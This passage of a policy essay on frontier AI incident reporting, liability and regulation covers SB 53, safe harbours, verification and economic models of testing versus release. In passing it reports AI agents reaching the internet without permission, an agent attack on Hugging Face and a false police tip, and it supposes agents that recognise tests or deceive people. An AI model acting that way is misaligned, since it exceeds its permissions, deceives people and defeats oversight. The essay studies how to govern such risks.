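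Regular reports could also include the total number of runs, which reports on single incidents leave out. If a company reported 40 breaches in two million runs last quarter and 50 in ten million this quarter, a regulator could see that the rate had fallen from 1 in 50,000 to 1 in 200,000. The company would also have to say whether its monitoring had changed.

California already requires companies to send quarterly summaries, but only of the assessments they choose to make. Arnold and Llerena warn that this kind of rule rewards companies for testing less, because a company that skips an assessment has nothing to send. Requiring a minimum set of assessments would fix this.

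### Secrecy, protection and checking

Companies will write more candidly about security flaws and training methods if their reports stay confidential. GovAI suggests trying safe harbours, which would protect companies from some consequences if they report early and honestly. A safe harbour should probably protect only the report, because if it also covered the harm, a company could escape responsibility for a serious attack by reporting it.

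Too much secrecy defeats the purpose of reporting, because other developers can't avoid a mistake they have never heard about. SB 53 restricts the summaries on internal use to officials with a specific need to know. Arnold and Llerena find it confusing that some state laws limit whether officials can share such information, since a warning about national security is of little use "locked away in a state agency in Illinois". They want states to share the information with the federal government, and the United States to exchange some of it with Britain's AISI and the EU. The EU's AI Act permits such exchanges under confidentiality agreements.

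Employees are another source, since they may know about incidents that their company has decided not to report. CalMatters reports that SB 53 protects employees whose work involves assessing the risk of critical safety incidents. The law also requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. But to be protected, an employee needs reason to believe that the company is breaking the law or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger through a catastrophic risk. Someone at OpenAI who saw agents exchanging messages in May might have found that difficult to show. The high threshold for reporting incidents therefore also limits which staff warnings the law protects.

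Someone independent should also check what companies report. The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (November 2026) examines how California could put SB 53 into practice. It describes the law as trusting companies to design their own safety measures and disclose the evidence, while government bodies verify their claims. It recommends that California strengthen its capacity to evaluate models and ensure that the government gets enough information on serious incidents.

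So far, these laws rely much more on trust than on verification. SB 53 doesn't require outside audits, and its incident form is too brief for an official to check much. Europe has a similar weakness. An open letter summarised by Uuk complains that the AI Act's most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves, and calls for the capacity to check their claims about computing power and test results. GovAI would require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses, and specify which records developers must keep. The second requirement is cheap and urgent, because an investigator will learn very little if the company has already deleted its agents' transcripts.

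### Did the incidents of 2026 lead to stricter rules?

In 2024, before any of this happened, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a broader California bill, SB 1047, which would have required annual outside audits and a way to shut models down. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote both SB 1047 and SB 53, told Mission Local that SB 1047 would have covered the Hugging Face attack. He has an obvious interest in saying so, but the bill's text reasonably supports his claim. It covered models that acted autonomously without a user's request, whether or not they deceived anyone. But it also required a demonstrable increase in the risk of critical harm, so OpenAI could have raised much the same objection as under SB 53.

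The attack changed some positions quickly. By late August OpenAI was asking California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had opposed (Constantin, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, 2026). In September Newsom ordered state agencies to develop new safety rules that revived parts of the bill he had vetoed (CalMatters, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*, 2026). His order can't change the definition of a critical safety incident, which only the legislature can rewrite.

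The federal government responded with demands and agreements. In September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a White House accord that committed them to controls and audits. In October, after Anthropic disclosed the visa applications, the White House's AI task force said that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models. It put Emil Michael, a senior defence official, in charge of designing the reporting process. The next day, three federal agencies published voluntary practices for preparing for incidents during training. Ignoring the task force would be politically risky, as Anthropic's experience with Fable shows, but Hoefer mentions no statute behind the demand.

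Congress has been slower. The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) grew out of a draft from June, before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, so the attack can't be the reason its sponsors began writing it, though it may have improved the bill's prospects. The AI Incident Reporting Act deals with reporting more directly. Neither bill had become law by 30 November, when Fischer and Presta wrote that no federal law clearly required companies to report these escapes. Supporters will have to reintroduce both bills if they don't pass before the new Congress meets in January 2027.

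A federal reporting duty could replace part of the state system. SB 53 lets the Office of Emergency Services accept reports made under a suitable federal standard instead of its own. If Congress copied the states' definition of a reportable incident, companies would report to one recipient but would still have no clear duty to report an attack like the one on Hugging Face.

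## What economic models say about learning before and after release

California mostly lets a company release a frontier AI model and report serious trouble afterwards, while American drug law requires trials before a drug is sold. Economists have studied this choice since the 1980s, using mathematical models of a company that may cause harm and a government that wants to prevent it. These economic models leave out much, but they show which assumptions favour testing a product for longer and which favour releasing it and monitoring the results.

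### Shavell's four factors

In the standard comparison, *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (1983), Harvard Law School economist Steven Shavell named four factors that determine whether liability or regulation controls a risk better: who knows more about the risk, whether the company could pay for the harm, whether anyone would sue it, and what each system costs to run.

Companies usually know more than regulators about the risks they create, which favours liability. A frontier AI developer has records of its own tests and internal incidents, so it can judge better than an official which precautions are worthwhile, and liability gives it a reason to use what it knows. But the government may know more about some parts of the risk, such as which networks foreign hackers are trying to enter. *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell, 1983) covers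 this case by splitting the harm into a part that only the company can estimate and a part that only the regulator can. A company that underestimates the second part will take too little care, even if it expects to pay for all the harm it causes.

The case for regulation is stronger when the possible harm is far more than the developer could pay for. Suppose an AI developer has $100 billion in assets, and its model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing $1 trillion of damage. The expected harm is $1 billion, but the company can lose only its $100 billion, so its expected loss is $100 million. It therefore has a financial reason to spend only up to a tenth of what the risk would justify on safety. Much smaller harms can use up a small company's assets, as Character.AI's bankruptcy suggests.

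Liability is also weak if victims can't tell who harmed them, as with the false tip that Claude sent to the Philadelphia police. Shavell (2008), in *Liability for Accidents*, suggests that if a company has to pay for only a fraction *q* of the harm it causes, courts can multiply the damages by 1/*q*. If one in ten victims of fraud by AI agents could trace the agent to its developer, each of those victims would receive ten times their loss. But courts would need a good estimate of *q*, and nobody has one for AI agents.

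Either system could be cheaper to run. Shavell cites estimates that lawsuits cost a dollar or more in legal and other expenses for every dollar a victim receives. But these costs arise only after harm, whereas a regulator has to check safe products too. Checking thousands of small software firms would be expensive, but checking the few companies that build frontier models is fairly cheap.

### Combining a minimum standard with liability

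These factors suggest liability for ordinary damage and regulation for catastrophes, but a government can use both for the same risk. In Shavell's model, a company spends *x* on care, which lowers the probability *p*(*x*) of an accident that does harm *h*. The best level of care for society minimizes

$$x + p(x)\,h.$$

A company that faces only lawsuits minimizes

$$x + p(x)\,q\,\min(h, y),$$

where *q* is the chance that someone sues and *y* is the company's assets. If *q* is below 1 or *y* is below *h*, the company ignores part of the harm and spends too little.

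A regulator could require a minimum level of care instead. But it doesn't know how dangerous each company is, so it has to set one standard for all of them, which is too strict for the safest companies and too weak for the most dangerous. Adding liability pushes the dangerous companies to do more than the minimum. The regulator can then set the standard lower than it would without liability, which saves the safer companies some money.

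This stops working if *q* or *y* is very low, because the threat of a lawsuit then never leads anyone to exceed the minimum. An AI agent that deletes a customer's files is a good case for using both the standard and the threat of a lawsuit. If an AI model helped to start an epidemic, the harm would far exceed any company's assets, so the standard would have to provide nearly all the protection.

Kolstad, Ulen and Johnson (1990), in *Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation*, found a different reason to combine regulation with liability, which applies even to a rich company that is certain to be sued. Under negligence, a company pays only if it took less care than a court considers reasonable, and the court decides this after the accident. An AI developer may have no idea whether a court would expect 500 test runs or 500,000. It may then do too little testing, because another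 thousand runs would barely change its chance of losing and it might win without them. If it has a fairly good idea of what the court will expect, it may do too much, because a little extra care makes it much less likely to lose.

A legal minimum reduces uncertainty about what courts will require, since the company knows that no court will accept less. Kolstad and colleagues show in a 1987 working paper that raising the minimum always makes the company more careful. The minimum should be below the ideal level of care, because the remaining threat of liability leads the company to make up the difference. A minimum does harm if companies are already too careful. Ewerhart and Schmitz (1998), in a comment on this work, found that the argument needs a mild extra assumption. The working paper gives genetic engineering as an example of a technology with great legal uncertainty. AI agents are probably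 in that position now, with few court judgments to guide companies, so the argument supports a modest set of compulsory tests alongside liability.

### A model of approval and withdrawal

Shavell and Kolstad assume that companies and regulators have fixed information about a danger. *Regulation with Experimentation* (Henry, Loseto and Ottaviani, 2018) lets them learn about it gradually. A product is either good or bad for society, and *q* is now the probability that it is good, given the evidence so far. Before release, the company can pay for tests. The results are noisy, but on average they raise *q* if the product is good and lower it if the product is bad. After release, evidence keeps arriving, perhaps at a different speed. Collecting it costs nothing directly, but a bad product does harm for as long as people use it.

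The ideal regulator in this model uses three thresholds. It tests a product until *q* falls low enough to reject it or rises high enough to approve it, and it withdraws an approved product if *q* later falls too far. Suppose the thresholds are 40 percent for rejection, 75 percent for approval and 55 percent for withdrawal. If a product starts at 65 percent and tests raise *q* to 75 percent, the regulator approves it. If incident reports then lower *q* to 60 percent, the product stays on the market, although the regulator would not approve a new product with the same *q*.

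That may look inconsistent, but there is a reason for it. If a good product brings a benefit of 10 a month and a bad one does harm of 20, the expected value of keeping it on sale is

$$10q - 20(1-q),$$

which is zero when *q* is two-thirds. The regulator should wait until *q* is somewhat lower before withdrawing the product, because the next month's evidence may be good and withdrawal in this model is final. AI differs here. Anthropic's Fable 5 returned less than three weeks after the company switched it off. If a regulator can suspend an AI model, have it tested and let it return, it should act on weaker evidence than these thresholds suggest.

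Companies in the model earn the same from a good product as from a bad one, because customers can't tell the difference. With no rules, a company would skip the tests, release the product at once and never withdraw it. Henry and colleagues compare three ways to prevent this:

- liability, which charges the company for the time a bad product spends on the market;
- a power to order withdrawal, with no approval beforehand;
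- authorization, which combines approval with the power to withdraw.

The best choice depends on how much a good product helps people other than the company. If the company captures all the benefit, making it pay for all the harm gives it the same incentives as the ideal regulator, so no other rule is needed. But a vaccine also protects people who never bought it, so its maker receives only part of the benefit. If it had to pay for all the harm, it would give up on tests too early and release good products too late. The power to withdraw a product discourages testing less than full liability does, because a company whose product turns out to be bad can keep what it has already earned.

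Henry and colleagues conclude that if the benefit to others is small, a regulator should use authorization at the ideal thresholds and add some liability. If it is large, the regulator should drop liability and be more lenient about both approval and withdrawal. During the COVID-19 pandemic, several governments promised vaccine makers protection from lawsuits. The US Supreme Court ruled in 2008 that federal approval shielded a medical device maker from such claims, but ruled in 2009 that it did not shield a drug maker. A law requiring approval for AI models would also raise the question of whether approval protects developers from lawsuits.

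Frontier AI could bring large benefits to people who never pay for it, for example through medical research. But this economic model supports leniency because companies might otherwise abandon useful products. AI companies are still releasing new models every few months, so the case for protecting them from lawsuits is weak at present.

The evidence for leniency also calls for caution. Henry and colleagues point out that American aircraft regulation fits their prediction, since one manufacturer approved 90 percent of the design decisions for its own aircraft and the Boeing 737 MAX received its certificate 394 days after its first flight. Two 737 MAX aircraft then crashed, in Indonesia and Ethiopia. Regulators may be lenient because they have too few staff or are too close to the industry, and the model leaves out both possibilities.

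The model's most doubtful assumption when applied to AI is that everyone sees the evidence. Henry and colleagues defend this assumption for drugs because companies must disclose trial results and side effects, though they also mention that the company selling Vioxx withheld some of this information. In AI, OpenAI's agents had been reaching the internet without permission for weeks before anyone outside the company knew.

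### Test longer or release now: an example with two periods

A small example shows how much it matters whether withdrawal stops the harm. A regulator is considering an AI agent that will be on the market for at most two periods, after which a newer one replaces it. The agent has an 80 percent chance of being safe and a 20 percent chance of being faulty. A safe agent brings a benefit of 10 in each period, and a faulty one does harm of 20.

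The regulator can test the agent in the first period, at a cost of 1, and release it in the second if it passes. The tests catch 80 percent of faulty agents and never fail a safe one. Alternatively, the regulator can release the agent in the first period. A period of real use reveals any fault, and the regulator withdraws the agent if it has one.

Testing first gives an expected value of

$$-1 + 0.8 \times 10 - 0.2 \times 0.2 \times 20 = 6.2.$$

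Releasing now gives

$$0.8 \times (10 + 10) - 0.2 \times 20 = 12.$$

Releasing now is much better because the public gets an extra period of benefit from an agent that is probably safe, and a faulty one does harm for only one period before it is withdrawn. If nobody noticed or reported the fault, a faulty agent would do harm in both periods and the value would fall from 12 points to 8, so the power to withdraw is worth 4 points.

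Now suppose that withdrawal doesn't stop the harm. Perhaps criminals have copied the agent, and it goes on causing harm of 20 a period for five periods after its release, or 100 in total. All the other numbers stay the same. Testing first now gives

$$-1 + 0.8 \times 10 - 0.2 \times 0.2 \times 100 = 3,$$

and releasing now gives

$$0.8 \times (10 + 10) - 0.2 \times 100 = -4.$$

The regulator should test first. With these numbers, the answer changes once the harm would last about three periods.

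The tests also have to be good enough. If they caught only 30 percent of faulty agents, perhaps because the agents recognised them as tests, releasing an agent that had passed would have an expected value of

$$0.8 \times 10 - 0.2 \times 0.7 \times 100 = -6.$$

The regulator should then refuse even an agent that passes the tests. Weak tests strengthen the case for early release only if someone can undo the harm.

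*Approval regulation and learning, with application to timing of merger control* (Ottaviani and Wickelgren, 2024) models a regulator that learns how harmful an activity is only after it has begun, when undoing it is costly. The paper applies this model to company mergers, which are hard to reverse once two firms have combined. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) recommends that a regulator first choose between immediate release and a trial in a sandbox, a restricted setting, and then use the results to decide whether to release or withdraw the system. It also explains that a tax on AI equal to its expected harm would not be enough, because developers and regulators disagree about the risk and the regulator can't observe what each developer believes.

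### Acemoglu and Lensman against Gans

Macroeconomists disagree about how fast the economy should adopt AI, largely because they make different assumptions about learning. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024), Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman model a technology that raises productivity but may turn out to be dangerous. Industries that have adopted it may then be unable to switch back. Acemoglu and Lensman conclude that adoption should be gradual, so that society can learn more before too many industries depend on the technology. If the possible damage grows with the technology's productivity, it can be best to adopt a faster-improving technology more slowly.

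In *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (2025), Joshua Gans changes an earlier model's assumption that people learn about a technology's danger as time passes, whether or not they use it. If people discover some harms only by using AI, slow adoption delays the discovery. Faster adoption can then be better, because problems appear sooner and regulators can respond to them. The argument is stronger if society can reverse adoption.

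People find faults in AI agents both before and after release. SecureBio found a weakness in GPT-6.2 Astra before the public had used it, while the jailbreak that alarmed officials about Fable became known only after its release. Gans is therefore right that waiting would leave some faults undiscovered. But finding them may not require much use. Suppose an agent does serious harm in one run in 10,000. By the rule of three, 30,000 runs have a 95 percent chance of including at least one such case, and would include three on average. A full release with 10 million runs a day would cause about 1,000 such cases on the first day.

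A limited release can therefore provide much of the information Gans wants with a small fraction of the harm. California did something similar with Cruise, which at first could charge for driverless rides only at night and on certain streets. Small trials still miss some problems, because trusted customers don't behave like criminals and some failures appear only when many agents interact, as at OpenAI in July. When harm can't be undone, even one case may be too many, and Acemoglu and Lensman's caution is more convincing.

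### The case for AI liability

A regulator can't do any of these calculations without estimates of the danger, and experts disagree widely about how dangerous frontier AI is. In *The Case for AI Liability* (2025), the law professor Gabriel Weil treats this disagreement as a reason to rely on liability, which needs no prior agreement on the risk. A developer that believes its agent is safe can release it and expect to pay little, but if it is wrong, it pays for the harm that follows. Weil was replying to Kevin Frazier, who supported a federal moratorium on state AI rules because he feared that 50 sets of liability rules would burden small developers and that judges lacked the expertise to apply them.

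Weil also argues that liability matters most for people who are not the developer's customers. A dissatisfied customer can put pressure on the developer by switching to another company, but a stranger whose computer an agent attacks cannot.

Weil prefers strict liability, under which a company pays for the harm it causes no matter how careful it was. Courts applying the negligence rule ask narrow questions, such as whether a driver who hit someone was speeding or texting, not whether the trip was worth the danger. Weil expects them to ask whether an AI developer followed the usual safety practices, rather than whether it should have built the system at all. Strict liability would also address part of Frazier's objection, since it sets no precautions that could differ from state to state.

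Following usual practice is not always a defence, however. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) cites a 1932 case in which an American court held a tugboat's owners at fault for having no working radio, even though most tugboats had none, because a radio cost little compared with the cargo it could have saved. A court could likewise find the AI industry's normal tests inadequate. But the victim would have to identify a cheap precaution that would have worked, which is difficult when AI companies reveal little about how they manage risk.

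A Rhode Island bill that Weil helped to design, SB 358, would remove this difficulty in some cases. Suppose a user asks an agent to start a profitable internet business, and the agent secretly steals people's identities. The developer would have to pay the victims if they showed that the agent's conduct would be unlawful in a human, and that neither the user nor any company that had modified the agent intended it or could reasonably have foreseen it. The victims would not have to show what the developer should have done differently.

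*Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations* (De Chiara, Manna and Singh, 2025) models a professional who can check an AI system's advice before acting on it. Making the professional liable gives him a good reason to check, while making the developer liable gives it a reason to improve the system's accuracy but may lead the professional to check less. De Chiara and colleagues find that making the user liable is worthwhile only if it leads to checking, and that the developer should be liable once the system is accurate enough. Users' checks also reveal faults, so developers who become liable may hear about fewer faults unless they look for them themselves.

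For the largest risks, ordinary damages are not enough, because a bankrupt company can't pay and there may be no working courts after a catastrophe. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, Weil proposes charging the company earlier, when a smaller harm reveals the larger risk. In his example, an AI system running a drug trial can't find enough volunteers, so it manipulates people into taking part, and some suffer severe side effects. The company would compensate them and also pay punitive damages, because a system that deceives people in this way might have done something far worse.

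How well this works depends on the number of such warnings. Suppose a catastrophe would do $5 trillion of harm, and the most a company and its insurers can pay at once is $10 billion. If there are 1,000 warnings for every catastrophe, courts can charge

$$\frac{\$5\text{ trillion}}{1{,}000} = \$5\text{ billion}$$

for each one, which the company can afford. If there are only ten, the charge would have to be $500 billion each time, and the company would go bankrupt long before it had paid for the whole risk. Weil accepts that in this case a government may need a system of prior approval like the FDA's.

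Warnings may be rarest for the most dangerous systems. Weil notes that an AI system that better understands its situation might behave well until it had a chance to do something much more ambitious. He also concedes that courts can't easily deal with long chains of causes, that developers might move to countries with weaker rules, and that liability gives them too little reason to fund safety research that benefits their competitors.

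The proposal also loses some of liability's main advantage. Courts can award ordinary damages without anyone agreeing on the size of the risk, but to set these punitive damages, a judge or jury would have to estimate how likely the catastrophe had been, which the experts dispute. The proposal is still useful if the estimates are rough, since even a low one would make companies pay more for these risks than they do now. But it can't replace safety rules for harms that might come with little or no warning.

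### Incentives to look for harm

Strict penalties can also make a company less willing to learn about its own product. In *Choosing Ignorance in the Manufacture of Toxic Products* (1997), the law professor Wendy Wagner argued that American law rewarded chemical companies for not studying the long-term effects of their products. Victims had to prove that a chemical had made them ill, and they often had no evidence if the manufacturer had never tested it.

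Compulsory disclosure can also discourage companies from studying the risks of their products. In *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, Mitchell Polinsky and Steven Shavell compared a rule that companies must publish what they learn with a rule that lets them choose. The compulsory rule gives customers more of what the company knows. But a company that can withhold bad results has less to fear from a study, so it may do more of them. Customers can therefore be better off under the voluntary rule. In their model, compulsory disclosure does not discourage research under strict liability, because a company that must pay for harm whether or not it knew of the risk gains nothing by staying ignorant.

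Suppose an AI company could search its agents' records for a serious fault, at a cost of $1 million. There is a 10 percent chance that a fault exists, and the search would find it. Reporting it would cost the company $50 million in penalties and compensation. If the company finds the fault and says nothing, or never looks, there is a 20 percent chance that outsiders discover it, which would cost $100 million. Never looking has an expected cost of

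$$0.1 \times 0.2 \times \$100\text{ million} = \$2\text{ million}.$$

The table compares this with the other choices and shows what happens as the rules change.

| Expected cost in millions of dollars | Original rules | Penalty for hiding a known fault raised to $400 million | Cost of reporting also cut to $5 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search and report | 6 | 6 | 1.5 |
| Search and say nothing | 3 | 9 | 9 |
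| Never search | 2 | 2 | 2 |

Under the original rules, the company does best by not searching for faults. With a heavier penalty for concealment, a company that has already found a fault is better off reporting it, but the company still prefers not to search. Cutting the cost of reporting, as a safe harbour would, makes the company prefer to search, but it also gives the company less reason to prevent faults.

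A minimum duty to search works differently, by removing the last row. If that were the only change, the company would search and say nothing, at a cost of $3 million. Combined with the heavier penalty, the duty leads the company to report even if reporting still costs $50 million. Governments therefore need to use these remedies together. The duty also has to specify what counts as a proper search, or a company could choose tests unlikely to find anything.

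Real organizations can avoid knowledge without anyone deciding to. Kierans and colleagues cite research that found oversight of Japan's nuclear industry before the 2011 Fukushima disaster encouraged "strategic overlooking" of uncomfortable knowledge while companies formally followed the rules. They fear the same could happen when AI companies use their most advanced systems internally. They want companies to record how they weighed each risk, and argue that good records also help a careful company in court, though that argument is unlikely to persuade a company with something to hide.

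The EU's new directive can excuse a company for a defect that nobody could have discovered, and British drug makers have a similar defence, according to research that Henry and colleagues cite. Such a defence is reasonable when many independent scientists can study a product. But when only the developer can examine an AI model closely, its decision not to look partly determines what anyone knows. Courts could address this by asking what a proper search would have found.

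Weil's punitive damages would make good rules on searching and reporting more important, since a company would have much more to lose by revealing a near miss. Penalties for concealment also have to be large enough to make up for the chance of getting away with it. In the example, hiding a fault is cheaper than reporting it unless the penalty exceeds

$$\frac{\$50\text{ million}}{0.2} = \$250\text{ million}.$$

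With the same 20 percent chance of discovery, SB 53's maximum fine of $1 million would deter concealment only if reporting cost the company less than $200,000.
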